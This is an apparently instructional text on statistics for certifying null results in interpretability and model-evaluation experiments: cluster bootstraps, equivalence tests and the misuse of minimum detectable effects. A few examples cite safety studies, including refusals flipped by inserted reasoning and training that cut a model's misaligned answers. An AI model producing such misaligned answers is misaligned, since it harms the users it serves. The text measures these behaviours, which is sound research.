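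A clearer case in the same paper is a correction that Braun subtracts from the test statistic, estimated from a random split of the reference items. When Braun repeated the split with eight seeds, the correction varied 1.30 to 1.56 times as much as the distribution that the test compared it with. Treating the correction as known gave one result a p-value of 0.0075. Including its variance raised the p-value to 0.0745, and Braun withdrew the finding.

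Refitting can be slow, but a suitable probe makes it fast. Braun used ridge regression, whose predictions are a fixed matrix multiplied by the labels. After about 6.5 seconds of preparation, 2,000 permutations took 2.4 seconds, against an estimated 1.9 hours for ordinary refitting. This shortcut works only when the inputs stay the same. A bootstrap changes them, so it has to refit the probe in full. The bootstrap is still worth the extra computation for a null claim, because the claim needs an interval and a permutation test gives only a p-value.

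### Separating the documents used for fitting and testing

A probe can learn to recognise a document instead of the concept. If a team puts 80% of its passages into the training set at random, nearly every test passage will share a document with at least one training passage. The probe may then score well on the test passages and poorly on new documents. The team therefore has to assign each whole document to either the training set or the test set.

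A bootstrap sample of 20 documents, drawn with replacement from a set of 20, contains about 13 different documents on average. If the program splits this sample at random, copies of the same document can land on both sides, and the probe is then tested on documents it was trained on. To prevent this, the program should split by the original document's identifier, which keeps all copies together. Even then, a probe trained on fewer distinct documents will usually do somewhat worse than the original probe, so the bootstrap accuracy estimates may be too low.

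A team can avoid refitting by fitting the direction once, on documents it does not use for the test. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) used both approaches. To measure how well probes detect correct answers, it used cross-validation that keeps related examples together. For steering, it fitted one direction on 200 questions and tested it on the other 617, because the steering claim was about a specific direction.

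If a team keeps the direction fixed, it can conclude only that this particular direction has little effect. To conclude that the fitting method does not find effective directions, it has to repeat the fit on different samples.

### When the result is a circuit

Repeating the whole analysis on each bootstrap data set can show that a finding depends heavily on the sample. Circuit discovery is the search for the small set of connections inside a model that carries out a task. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, made 100 bootstrap data sets and reran the full discovery procedure on each. For each pair of circuits, they divided the number of shared connections by the number that appeared in either circuit. Across three models and three tasks, this overlap averaged 0.561.

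They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if the average overlap is above 0.8. A report that a component is absent from a circuit is also a null result, and it means little if the component appears in many of the other 99 circuits.

The overlap was higher, at 0.790, with new data sets from the same general source than with bootstrap samples. Duplicated inputs may explain part of the gap, since a bootstrap sample contains fewer distinct inputs than a new data set of the same size. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) avoided duplicates by drawing four sets of 1,000 inputs without replacement from about 10,000. It also analysed each prompt template separately, because different templates can activate different circuits. On a grammar task in GPT-2 small, the templates fell into two groups whose circuits had almost nothing in common. Resampling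 single inputs from a mixture of templates would not show how much the circuit depends on the choice of templates.

### A statistic for which resampling rows fails

Duplicates do no harm to a mean, but they can ruin other statistics. An example is the participation ratio, the estimate of effective dimensions from the projection test. If λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the variances along the main axes of the data, the ratio is

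PR = (Σλ)² / Σλ²

It equals D when D axes have the same variance and the rest have none. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*, showed that the ordinary estimate is too low in small samples. With P inputs (rows), Q activation values per input (columns) and a true value of γ, under some simplifying assumptions,

1/PR ≈ 1/P + 1/Q + 1/γ

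on average. The bias arises because the calculation compares every row with every row, including itself. Two rows picked at random are the same row with probability 1/P. In a bootstrap sample, two different positions can also hold copies of one original row, again with a probability of about 1/P. The first term therefore roughly doubles, to 2/P.

With 120 independent inputs, 4,096 activation values and a true dimension of 40, the estimate from the original sample would be about 30, which is already too low. A typical bootstrap sample would give about 24, so a percentile interval around 24 could exclude both the true value and the original estimate.

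Reblitz-Richardson rejected the row bootstrap for this reason and used subsampling, which draws smaller samples without replacement. For OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, with 240 texts, the estimate was 14.7 and the interval was [14.3, 16.2]. Subsampling avoids duplicates, but a smaller sample has a larger 1/P, so the analysis still has to correct for the subsample's size. Chun and colleagues' estimator removes the bias by averaging only over combinations of different rows. Inside a bootstrap, it would also have to treat copies of a row as the same row.

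Noise can instead raise the estimated participation ratio because it spreads over all dimensions. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) estimated the ratio from activations averaged over several contexts, which still contain some noise. To correct for this, the paper split the contexts into two halves and used the covariance between them, since independent noise in one half does not correlate with noise in the other.

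A team can check for this kind of failure by comparing the average of the bootstrap estimates with the original estimate. For a mean over documents of equal length, the two should agree apart from simulation noise. If the gap is large compared with the spread of the bootstrap estimates, the percentile interval is in the wrong place, and running more repetitions will not correct it.

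## Checking the interval when there are few documents

The percentile interval from a cluster bootstrap is too narrow when there are few documents. The bootstrap treats the G sampled documents as the whole population, so it divides the sum of their squared deviations by G, but an unbiased variance estimate divides by G − 1. This shrinks the standard error by a factor of √((G − 1)/G), which is 0.89 with five documents and 0.97 with 20, regardless of the number of bootstrap repetitions.

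The interval also extends too few standard errors from the centre. The 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the bootstrap means lie about 1.96 standard errors out, as they would in a normal distribution. Because the standard error is estimated from the same few documents, the multiplier should instead be a t value, which is 2.78 with five documents and 2.09 with 20. Together, the two errors make the percentile interval about 63% as wide as the t interval with five documents and 91% as wide with 20.

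The table shows the consequences when documents are equally long and their average differences are roughly normal. The last column is the chance that the whole interval falls inside the margin when the true effect is exactly as large as the margin. For a correct 95% interval, this chance is at most 2.5%.

| Documents | Width relative to the t interval | Actual coverage of the "95%" interval | Wrongly certified nulls |
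|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 63% | 85% | up to 7.7% |
| 6 | 70% | 87% | up to 6.7% |
| 10 | 82% | 90% | up to 4.8% |
| 20 | 91% | 93% | up to 3.6% |
| 50 | 97% | 94% | up to 2.9% |

An interval that is even slightly too narrow makes a null claim easier to support than it should be, because the claim depends on the interval fitting inside the margin. The usual danger of a narrow interval is a false positive, but the narrowness also matters when a researcher finds no significant effect and wants to claim a null.

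Documents can also agree by chance. With five documents, about one sample in forty has a standard deviation less than 35% of the true value. The experiments used to certify a null tend to be the ones whose documents happened to agree. Unlike the percentile interval, the t interval allows for the possibility that the sample standard deviation is too small.

As an extreme example, suppose there are three documents, with average differences of 0.01, −0.02 and 0.03. The bootstrap has 27 equally likely draws, and the lowest and highest possible means, −0.02 and 0.03, each have a probability of 1/27, or 3.7%. This is more than the 2.5% cut from each tail, so the 95% percentile interval is the full range, [−0.02, 0.03]. That interval fits inside a margin of ±0.05, but the t interval, [−0.056, 0.069], does not.

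### Intervals for documents of equal length

The simplest remedy is a t interval on the document averages, which with 20 documents extends 2.09 standard errors to either side of their mean. In the running example this gives [−0.050, 0.070], compared with about [−0.045, 0.065] from the percentile method. Neither interval fits inside the margin, so the choice of method doesn't change the conclusion. It does change the conclusion for the six documents in the previous section, where only the percentile interval fits inside the margin.

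The t interval can fail when the document averages are very skewed. Suppose the ablation does nothing in 90% of documents and lowers the probability of the correct answer by 0.60 in the other 10%. The true mean effect is −0.06, which is outside the margin. A random sample of 20 documents has about a 12% chance of including none of the affected documents, and a sample of six has a 53% chance. A sample that misses them gives a narrow interval around zero. No statistical method can find an effect that is absent from the sample, so a team that suspects this pattern needs more documents, or documents chosen because the ablation might affect them.

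Sign-flipping doesn't assume a normal distribution. To test whether the true effect could be 0.05, for example, a team can follow these steps:

1. Subtract 0.05 from each document's average difference.
2. Flip the sign of each result, or leave it alone, with equal probability.
3. Compute the mean of the results.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for every possible pattern of signs, or for about 10,000 random patterns if there are many documents.
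5. Take as the p-value the share of patterns whose mean is at least as far from zero as the mean before any flipping.

If the true effect is 0.05 and the document averages vary symmetrically around it, each deviation is as likely to be positive as negative, so the flipped data sets are as likely as the real one. Repeating the test for other values gives an interval made up of all the values the test does not reject.

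The p-values are coarse with few documents. Five documents have 32 sign patterns, and at least two of them (the original and its mirror image) are as extreme as the data, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/32, or 0.0625. The test therefore can't reject any value at the 5% level, and the 95% interval is infinitely wide. With six documents, the smallest p-value is 2/64, or 0.031, and the test can reject a value only if all six averages lie on the same side of it. For the six documents above, the 95% interval runs from the lowest average to the highest, [−0.05, 0.09].

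That interval is very wide, but it shows how much six documents can establish without assuming anything about the distribution's shape. The t interval is narrower because it assumes normality, which six values are too few to confirm. Sign-flipping assumes symmetry instead, so it also fails when one document in ten has a large effect.

The wild cluster bootstrap extends the same idea to regressions. It fits the regression with the effect fixed at the value under test, then repeatedly multiplies all of each document's residuals by one random sign, +1 or −1, and recomputes the t-statistic. For a plain mean over documents of equal length, this gives the same p-values as sign-flipping. It becomes useful when the analysis also adjusts for other variables, such as passage length or topic.

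### Documents of unequal length

The ordinary clustered standard error is too small when one document supplies a large share of the passages. That document pulls the overall mean towards its own average, so its deviation from the overall mean is smaller than it should be.

In an earlier variation on the six documents, document 1 supplied 20 passages and the other five supplied four each. The average over all 40 passages was 0.042. Document 1's average was 0.09, which is 0.048 above the overall average but 0.096 above the average of the other passages (−0.006).

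Bias-reduced variance estimates correct for this. The usual version divides each document's squared contribution by one minus its share of the passages, so document 1's contribution doubles and each of the others grows by 11%.

The cluster jackknife makes a larger correction. It recomputes the mean with each document left out in turn, sums the squared changes from the original mean, multiplies the sum by (G − 1)/G and takes the square root. Leaving out document 1 changes the mean by 0.048, and leaving out any other document changes it by no more than about 0.010.

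The ordinary formula gives a standard error of 0.030 for these data, the bias-reduced version 0.037 and the jackknife 0.046. If the six document averages are equally variable, the three methods give about 72%, 84% and 101% of the true standard error on average, so the jackknife is the most accurate here. When all documents are the same length, the three methods give the same standard error for a mean, so a team can use whichever is easiest.

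Even with a good standard error, the interval needs the right t value. Six documents would usually give five degrees of freedom, but half of the passages come from one document, so the variance estimate depends mostly on a single deviation. A standard approximation for the bias-reduced estimate gives about 1.6 degrees of freedom, again assuming equally variable documents. This raises the t value from 2.57 to about 5.6. The 95% interval widens from [−0.035, 0.119] with the ordinary method to roughly [−0.16, 0.25]. The data could hardly support any claim about the average passage, although the average over documents is still usable.

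MacKinnon (2026), in *When Can We Trust Cluster-Robust Inference?*, describes two samples with 20 clusters each. In both, 19 clusters have 500 observations each. The last cluster has 10 observations in the first sample and 10,000 in the second. The first sample behaves almost like one with 19 equal clusters. In the second, the last cluster contains more than half the data, and MacKinnon expects every method to be very unreliable. Han and colleagues' formula for the effective number of clusters gives 19.0 for the first sample and 3.6 for the second.

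Giving every cluster equal weight could help in the second sample, as he notes, but in the first it would give ten observations as much influence as 500. He advises against doing it mechanically. For an ablation experiment, it is usually better to cap the number of passages per document when building the data set.

### How the methods perform on real data

MacKinnon reviews these methods for economists and tests them on two published studies. The first examined whether meeting successful women who had majored in economics made female students more likely to take another economics course. It had 627 students in 12 classes of 12 to 104, and the students who met these women were all in four of the classes. The second examined whether having poor classmates made children in 17 elite Delhi schools more likely to volunteer for a charity.

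He measured how often each method found an effect that did not exist. In the placebo tests, he kept the real outcomes and assigned a fake treatment at random. In the simulations, he kept the real design and generated artificial outcomes that were correlated within clusters. The table gives each method's false positive rate at the 5% level.

| Method | 12 classes, placebo | 12 classes, simulated | 17 schools, placebo | 17 schools, simulated |
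|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary clustered standard error, t with G − 1 degrees of freedom | 18.7 | 10.9 | 9.8 | 8.4 |
| Cluster jackknife, same t | 9.4 | 2.5 | 4.8 | 4.2 |
| Jackknife with adjusted scale and degrees of freedom | 4.6 | 2.7 | 4.8 | 4.1 |
| Wild cluster bootstrap, effect not fixed | 7.6 | 5.6 | 5.6 | 4.7 |
| Wild cluster bootstrap, effect fixed at the tested value | 6.3 | 5.8 | 5.2 | 4.9 |

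A false positive rate above 5% means the matching 95% interval is too narrow. The ordinary method, the most common in practice, performed worst in every column. MacKinnon writes that researchers should never trust it blindly unless there are very many clusters that differ little. The adjusted jackknife, which uses a method by Bruce Hansen, and the wild cluster bootstrap with the effect fixed did best overall.

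No method is right every time. The plain jackknife gave too many false positives in one test of the 12 classes and too few in the other. MacKinnon calls it a severe over-simplification to assume that a particular number of clusters, such as the 42 given in a well-known textbook, is enough. He would expect trouble with 50 clusters if they were so unequal that their effective number was 11.

These studies are harder cases than the running example because each student either met the speakers or didn't, so the estimate depended heavily on four classes. In a paired ablation experiment, every document appears both with and without the intervention. If the documents also have equal numbers of passages, the ordinary clustered method gives exactly the t interval on document averages, and the failures in the first row of the table don't apply. Those failures become relevant if a team compares an ablation's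 effect on two kinds of document, such as four court judgments and 16 news articles, because the precision of that comparison depends mainly on the four judgments.

When very few clusters receive the treatment, the wild bootstrap with the effect fixed can produce far too few false positives, which is the safer error for a null claim.

MacKinnon suggests some diagnostics that take little computation. If the ordinary and jackknife standard errors are very close, both are probably reliable. The estimates with one cluster left out, which the jackknife already produces, show whether the result depends on a single document. In the unequal example above, the two standard errors were 0.030 and 0.046, and leaving out document 1 changed the sign of the estimate. A team that finds either problem should not claim a null.

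### Zero events and zero-width intervals

A bootstrap interval with zero width is a sign that the method has failed. In one of Reblitz-Richardson's tests on GPT-OSS, none of 7 refusals turned into compliance. In the opposite test, inserting incriminating reasoning turned all 7 harmless requests from compliance to refusal. The score for how one-sided the model was came to 1.0. Its bootstrap interval had zero width because every resample of seven identical outcomes is the same.

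If seven independent attempts each succeed with probability p, the probability that all seven fail is (1 − p)⁷. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives p = 0.35, the exact one-sided 95% upper bound. The rule of three, which gave 0.43 earlier, is an approximation that is too cautious for small samples but accurate for larger ones (with 30 attempts it gives 0.10, and the exact bound is 0.095). By the same calculation, the true rate behind the 7 successes out of 7 could be as low as 0.65. So although the model appeared completely one-sided, the data are compatible with true rates of 0.35 in the first case and 0.65 in the second.

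Nadaf reports a similar interval. Removing the persona directions during training cut misaligned answers to zero, so the interval for the proportional reduction is [1.0, 1.0], which Nadaf describes as degenerate. The 2,100 answers came from only 83 prompts. If the prompts are the independent unit, the exact upper bound on the share of similar prompts that would produce any misaligned answer is about 3.5%. Compared with the original rate of 27.7%, this is a reduction of at least about 87%, ignoring uncertainty in the original rate. The finding is still strong, but the data do not establish a reduction of exactly 100%.

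Normal approximations fail in the same way when events are rare but not absent. Suppose a model answers 5% of questions wrongly and a team tests it on 20 independent questions. The usual 95% interval is p ± 1.96√(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the observed error rate and n is the number of questions. In 36% of such tests the model makes no errors, so the interval has zero width and misses the true rate. Overall, the interval contains the true rate only 64% of the time, or 92% of the time with 50 questions. Any team that reports a rate near 0% or 100% from a few dozen inputs should use an exact interval.

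### Resamples that cannot reach zero

Sometimes the design prevents any resample from giving an estimate of zero. Suppose a team measures an ablation's effect in three small models of one size and three large models of another, then fits a slope to see whether the effect grows with size. The effects are 0.010, 0.012 and 0.014 in the small models and 0.016, 0.018 and 0.020 in the large ones. With only two sizes, the slope is the difference between the groups' average effects divided by the difference in size. Every large model has a bigger effect than every small one, so every resample that contains both sizes gives a positive slope. A resample with only one size gives no slope, and software often discards it without warning.

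The bootstrap interval therefore has to exclude zero. If size had no influence, the six effects would still separate this cleanly, in one direction or the other, in 2 of the 20 possible arrangements, or 10% of the time, so a test with a 5% false-positive rate can't be positive in every such case. With one model of each size, every usable resample gives the same slope, and the interval has no width.

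A null claim can fail in the same way. If the margin is ±0.05 and all the document averages lie within it, no resample can fall outside it, so a percentile interval will fall within the margin however few documents there are. Before interpreting a bootstrap interval, a team can check what range of values the resamples could have produced. The interval provides no evidence about values outside that range.

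### A narrow interval from five datasets

Li (2026), in *When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?*, compared methods for estimating, from past records, what a rule for targeting customers or patients would have achieved. A method that only reweights the records had a larger relative error than one that also models the outcomes, by 0.015 on average. Resampling five datasets as clusters gave an interval of [0.005, 0.027] for this difference.

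Li warns that this interval is narrow because the gaps within datasets are similar, not because five clusters contain much information. The same applies to every other clustered interval in the paper. One of the five datasets is so small and noisy that Li considers the effective number of clusters closer to four.

As a rough check, the two methods' published median errors differ by −0.001, 0.037, 0.009, 0.002 and 0.016 in the five datasets. The mean difference is 0.013, with a t interval of [−0.006, 0.031], which includes zero. These are differences between medians, while Li's figure is an average over many configurations, so the two intervals don't measure quite the same quantity. Still, five datasets don't seem enough to exclude zero by the more cautious method. Li also reports that the reweighting method was worse in 72.6% of the configurations, which describes this benchmark well but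 doesn't add any datasets.

In the same paper, a variant of the second method differed from the original by only −0.0002. The two produced identical results in 96.6% of configurations, because the benchmark's settings almost never activated the feature that distinguishes them. A tight interval around zero can therefore mean that the two conditions were effectively the same.

### Two intervals from the same design

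The number of documents alone doesn't determine how informative an interval is. In *No Detectable Change in Side-Level WER from Prompt-Level Context*, Cochran, Dodson and Nore (2026) tested whether background information helps a model transcribe interviews. They used 19 cassette sides recorded with eight interviewees in the 1970s and 1980s. The model transcribed each side with and without a prompt that contained names, a short biography and a list of local terms. The outcome was the word error rate, the number of wrong, missing and extra words as a percentage of the words in a corrected transcript. They registered the hypotheses and froze the analysis code before scoring the main batch.

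For OpenAI's gpt-4o-transcribe, the median paired difference was +0.6 percentage points, with a 95% interval of [−1.1, 1.0]. Earlier work on air-traffic recordings found that prompts roughly halved a smaller model's error rate. On these tapes, the operator had corrected 15% to 50% of the words in earlier machine drafts, so a halving would be far outside the interval, and the result is a bounded null for effects of that size.

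Cochran and colleagues tested Google's gemini-2.5-flash with the same sides, prompts and reference transcripts, but judged the estimates too unstable to support a similar conclusion, probably because some transcripts went badly wrong. Without a prompt, the weaker of the two systems, presumably Gemini, produced repetitive or otherwise faulty text with an error rate above 100% on 5 of the 19 sides, and the stronger system did so on one. When an error rate can jump by dozens of points on a single side, 19 paired differences give little information about a one-point change.

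The narrower interval also needs some caution, because the bootstrap resampled cassette sides although several came from the same interviewee. If ρ were 0.30, as in the running example, and each interviewee had supplied about the same number of sides, an interval that used the t distribution and treated the eight interviewees as clusters would be about 50% wider, or roughly ±1.5 points. That calculation is for a mean, so it is only a guide for a median. An interval of that width would still exclude a halving of the error rate.

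Cochran and colleagues found a more serious problem when they ran the transcription again. The results varied more between runs than between prompts. The published interval describes one set of transcripts, and they say it does not bound the effect over repeated runs. They also had not fixed a margin in advance, so they present the bound of about one point as an after-the-fact interpretation. Resampling documents from a single run can't show how much a second run would differ, so a team whose model samples its output needs at least a few repeated runs.

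### Counting false positives on your own data

A team can test its whole procedure on a comparison that it knows has no effect. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) did this in *Prompt Sensitivity in Tool-Augmented Model Comparisons*, a study of how the wording of a question affects the accuracy gap between two language models. They used a bootstrap over questions to test whether giving the models tools changed how sensitive the gap was to wording.

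One study checked its bootstrap by randomly splitting the results from a single condition into two halves within each question, then testing the halves against each other as if they were different conditions. Any significant result was therefore a false positive. The overall false-positive rate was 2.5%, below the intended 5%, but it was 12% in one comparison, on questions about molecules. For that comparison, the study added a second test that randomly swaps the two conditions' results within each question. This test gave 12 false positives in 180 trials (6.7%), which is compatible with 5% given the number of trials.

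The average over all comparisons would have hidden the problem, so it is important to run the check on the specific comparison that supports the claim. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski also point out that both tests may work less well on their real conditions, which differed a lot in accuracy, than on the check's two random halves of one condition, which have the same average accuracy. They therefore treat their counts of significant results as exploratory.

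With clustered data, splitting the answers within each input tests the scoring and the analysis code, but it can't show whether a team chose the right independent unit. If a team samples ten answers per passage and compares five of them with the other five, both halves come from the same document. Their difference contains no variation between documents, so an interval that ignores clustering would pass the check.

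A version that swaps labels for whole documents does test this. In the running example, the team would do the following:

1. For each of the 20 documents, toss a coin. On heads, swap the "ablated" and "untouched" labels for all six of its passages, which reverses the sign of their paired differences.
2. Compute the interval exactly as in the real analysis.
3. Record whether the interval excludes zero.
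4. Repeat 1,000 times.

Random swapping makes the true average difference zero and keeps the passages of each document together. A correct 95% interval would exclude zero in about 5% of the repetitions. The naive interval, with its standard error of 0.018, would exclude zero in about 20%, the percentile interval from the cluster bootstrap in about 7%, and the t interval in about 5%. With 1,000 repetitions, the measured percentage is accurate to within about 1.4 percentage points, which is enough to distinguish the naive interval from the others but barely enough to distinguish 7% from 5%.

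If the analysis fits a probe or chooses a layer on the same documents, that step has to run again in every repetition. The check can't correct for a sample that lacks an important kind of document, because it only swaps labels among the documents the team already has.

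## Turning the interval into a verdict

An ordinary significance test assumes there is no effect, so noisy data make a null result more likely. An equivalence test instead assumes that the effect is at least as large as the margin, and it supports a null claim only if the data contradict that assumption.

### Two one-sided tests

An effect as large as the margin could be a fall of δ or more, or a rise of δ or more. The team tests each possibility separately, usually at the 5% level. Let d be the estimate, SE its standard error and t the value that cuts off 5% in one tail. The data reject a fall of δ or more if

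(d + δ)/SE > t

and they reject a rise of δ or more if

(δ − d)/SE > t

Rearranging gives d − t·SE > −δ and d + t·SE < δ. The left-hand sides are the ends of an interval that extends t standard errors either side of the estimate. It leaves 5% in each tail, so it is a 90% interval. Both tests reject exactly when the whole interval lies between −δ and +δ.

A 90% interval gives a 5% test because the true effect can't be both a rise of δ and a fall of δ. At most one of the two rejections can therefore be wrong, and the chance of that is at most 5%. Requiring the 95% interval to fit inside the margin is the same test at the 2.5% level.

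Passing the test shows that the effect is negligible by the team's standard. Patra and Jha point out that this is different from showing that the effect is exactly zero.

### Four possible verdicts

The significance test and the equivalence test have different null hypotheses, and each can reject or not, so together they have four possible outcomes. The table gives an example of each for 20 documents and a margin of 0.05. The last row is the running example.

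| Verdict | Estimate | 95% interval (does it exclude zero?) | 90% interval (is it inside ±0.05?) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect | 0.080 | [0.038, 0.122], yes | [0.045, 0.115], no |
| Certified null | 0.010 | [−0.021, 0.041], no | [−0.016, 0.036], yes |
| Real but negligible | 0.025 | [0.004, 0.046], yes | [0.008, 0.042], yes |
| Inconclusive | 0.010 | [−0.050, 0.070], no | [−0.040, 0.060], no |

The first verdict means only that the effect is not zero. To claim that the effect exceeds the margin, the team would need the whole 90% interval to lie beyond 0.05, but it starts at 0.045.

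The third verdict, that the ablation has an effect but one too small to matter, is common in very large experiments. A report should state both that the effect exists and that it is too small to matter, because giving only the significant p-value exaggerates the result and claiming "no effect" is wrong.

The second verdict also needs a positive control that worked.

### The running example

If the team ignores the documents and treats its 120 passages as independent, the standard error is 0.018 and the 90% interval is [−0.020, 0.040]. The interval fits inside the margin of 0.05, so the team would declare a null result. The test against a rise of 0.05 has the larger p-value of the two tests, at 0.014.

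With documents as clusters, the standard error is 0.029. The t value for 20 documents is 1.73, so the 90% interval is [−0.040, 0.060]. The p-value against a rise of 0.05 is 0.09, so the correct verdict is inconclusive.

The design made an inconclusive verdict very likely. If the ablation had no effect, about 7% of experiments this size would certify a null, about 5% would find a false effect, and the other 88% would be inconclusive.

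The team can still reject a fall of five points or more (p = 0.026), because the lower end of the interval, −0.040, is inside the margin. It can't reject a rise of five points. Tan calls this a split verdict and recommends stating the two directions separately. The team needs no correction for reporting whichever direction passed, again because only one of the two rejections could be wrong.

This half of the result may be the more useful one in an ablation study. If the model relied on the ablated direction to answer correctly, removing it should lower the probability of the correct answer. The data limit any such average loss to less than five points, but they don't show whether the ablation helps.

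### Why a small MDE is not enough

As a shortcut, researchers often accept a null if the result is not significant and the minimum detectable effect is no larger than the margin. They reason that the experiment would have detected an effect large enough to matter.

Suppose the MDE and the true effect both equal the margin. At 80% power, the experiment misses the effect 20% of the time, and every miss satisfies the rule. The rule therefore gives a wrong null verdict in one in five such experiments, while the equivalence test does so in at most one in twenty.

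The rule can also accept data that are compatible with effects larger than δ. When the MDE equals δ, the standard error is δ/2.80. An estimate just under 1.96 standard errors is not significant, but its 95% interval extends another 1.96 standard errors above it, to about (3.92/2.80)δ, or 1.4δ.

With a margin of 0.05, such an experiment has a standard error of about 0.018. An estimate of 0.034 has a p-value of 0.057, so it counts as a null under the rule. Yet 0.034 is closer to the margin than to zero, and it is about four times as likely if the true effect is 0.05 as if there is no effect.

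The rule is attractive because it certifies a null more often than the equivalence test does, but it does so by accepting weaker evidence. If the true effect is zero and the MDE equals the margin, the rule certifies a null 95% of the time, against 75% for the equivalence test.

Requiring 95% power instead of 80% would correct the error rate. The MDE would then be 3.6 standard errors, and the running example would need 87 documents to bring the MDE down to the margin, compared with 53 at 80% power. At that size, the two methods accept the same estimates. In larger experiments the corrected rule is too strict, because it rejects any effect that is significant, even if it is negligible.

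In 1987, Schuirmann compared the two one-sided tests procedure with the "power approach" as ways to judge whether drugs have equivalent average bioavailability.

### Power calculated after the experiment

Hoenig and Heisey (2001) made the best-known objection to the power approach in *The Abuse of Power*. They found a large literature that recommended interpreting a non-significant result by calculating power afterwards, and they called this practice "fundamentally flawed".

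The worst version calculates the power to detect an effect of the size the experiment found. This "observed power" is usually just the p-value on another scale, as the University of Texas' *Common Misteaks* web page points out. A p-value of exactly 0.05 corresponds to an observed power of about 50%, and larger p-values correspond to lower power. In the running example, the p-value is 0.73 and the observed power is about 6%. Every clearly non-significant result has low observed power, so this figure can't show which experiments were too small.

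An MDE calculated from the observed spread is more informative, but it still doesn't take the estimate into account. This leads to what Hoenig and Heisey called the power approach paradox. The table shows three experiments that all estimate an effect of 0.030, with a margin of 0.05 and enough documents for normal intervals.

| Standard error | MDE | p-value | 90% interval | MDE rule | Significance and equivalence tests |
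|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 0.070 | 0.23 | [−0.011, 0.071] | Inconclusive | Inconclusive |
| 0.017 | 0.048 | 0.08 | [0.002, 0.058] | Null | Inconclusive |
| 0.010 | 0.028 | 0.003 | [0.014, 0.046] | Effect | Real but negligible |

The second experiment has more evidence of a non-zero effect than the first, yet only the second counts as a null under the MDE rule. Only the third experiment shows that the effect is smaller than the margin, but it doesn't count as a null under the rule because its estimate is significant.

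Pesticide regulators use the minimum detectable difference (MDD) to decide whether a non-significant result shows that a chemical is harmless. The MDD is the smallest estimate that would have been significant. In a large two-sided test, it is 1.96 standard errors, while the MDE is 2.80. Mair, Kattwinkel and colleagues (2020), in *The Minimum Detectable Difference (MDD) Concept for Establishing Trust in Nonsignificant Results*, found that a true effect the size of the MDD has only a 50% to 60% chance of producing a significant result.

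They simulated 2,000 experiments that compared animal counts in a pesticide-treated and an untreated group, with 3 to 10 samples in each. In half of the experiments the pesticide did nothing, and in the other half it reduced the population by 50%. They then filtered the non-significant results a second time, using the minimum detectable difference, the MDE, or the upper end of a one-sided 95% confidence interval.

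With a cut-off at a 70% reduction, the minimum detectable difference and the interval each rejected about 20% of the true nulls. But the minimum detectable difference accepted more than 40% of the non-significant results where there was a real effect, compared with little more than 20% for the interval. The minimum detectable effect (MDE) performed almost identically to the minimum detectable difference once the cut-off was adjusted for the MDE's higher power. The interval also did best for true reductions of 20% and 80%.

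Mair and colleagues counted any real effect that passed the filter as an error. If the true reduction is 50% and the interval lies below 70%, the interval's bound is correct, and the mistake is to treat the result as zero. Their interval filter is one half of an equivalence test, so the comparison also supports the equivalence test, although they did not simulate the full procedure.

In one of their worked examples, with four untreated samples and three treated ones, the p-value was 0.124 and the minimum detectable difference was a reduction of 55%. The upper end of the interval was 75%, so the experiment had not excluded reductions between 55% and 75%.

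### What the MDE is still good for

The MDE is still the right figure for planning, because it describes what a design can detect before there is an estimate. *Common Misteaks* accepts that power calculated from old data may help to plan a future study, but does not accept that it describes the study the data came from.

Replication Index's *The Use of “Post-Hoc Power” Calculations* (2026) also argues that not every power calculation made after data collection is invalid. It cites a 2024 warning by Giner-Sorolla and colleagues that the case against observed power does not apply to all such analyses. For example, after an experiment, a team could calculate the study's power to detect a margin set in advance. That figure doesn't depend on the estimate. It can show readers whether an inconclusive result was likely, but it doesn't replace the interval as evidence about the effect.

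MDRC's *Why Estimates Below the Minimum Detectable Effect Can Be Statistically Significant*, written for researchers who evaluate social programmes, recommends reporting the MDE, which describes what the study was designed to detect, alongside the estimate and its interval, which describe what it found.

The same article explains that an estimate below the MDE can still be significant, contrary to a common misunderstanding. The MDE is a true effect of 2.80 standard errors, but an estimate only has to reach 1.96 standard errors to be significant. MDRC's rule of thumb is that an estimate about 70% as large as the MDE will be significant. In the running example, the MDE calculated with t values is 0.085, and any estimate above 0.060 would be significant.

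In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) studied what happens when a newer version of a language model takes over the scoring of research proposals. The two versions gave different scores. Zhang and Yang tested whether the gap would narrow if both versions received the same list of a proposal's known defects, and used a list from another proposal as the comparison. The correct list narrowed the gap by 0.214 standard deviations more than the mismatched one, with an interval of [0.059, 0.368]. This estimate was below the minimum detectable effect of 0.222 but clearly significant, at about 2.7 standard errors from zero.

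### Margins read off the data

Zhang and Yang reported exclusion bounds for their null results. An exclusion bound is the smallest margin that would have contained the 90% interval. They had not set a margin in advance. The table gives the bounds and MDEs for three of their comparisons, in standard deviations of the score.

| Comparison | Proposals | Estimate | 95% interval | Exclusion bound | MDE |
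|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct defect list against a mismatched one | 55 | +0.214 | [0.059, 0.368] | 0.344 | 0.222 |
| The same, on a third model family | 33 | −0.082 | [−0.493, 0.329] | 0.427 | 0.588 |
| Same background facts for both versions | 128 | +0.060 | [−0.039, 0.158] | 0.143 | 0.142 |

For a symmetric interval, the exclusion bound is the absolute value of the estimate plus 1.645 standard errors, while the MDE is 2.80 standard errors whatever the estimate. The bound is therefore smaller than the MDE when the estimate is within about 1.15 standard errors of zero, and larger when it is farther away. The bound and the MDE nearly agree in the last row only because the estimate there is close to 1.15 standard errors from zero. In the running example, the exclusion bound is 0.060 and the MDE is 0.085.

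An exclusion bound is a valid statement about the data. If the true effect is 0.060 or more in either direction, a correct procedure will produce a bound below the size of that effect at most 5% of the time. But it is a mistake to call the bound a margin and then claim that the effect is negligible, because every experiment has some exclusion bound and would pass an equivalence test whose margin came from its own interval.

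Zhang and Yang describe their figures as exclusion bounds, not as evidence of equivalence. Tan argues that when a paper gives no threshold, an author who reads a non-significant result as "no effect" has implicitly decided that only effects outside the interval matter, wherever its ends happen to be.

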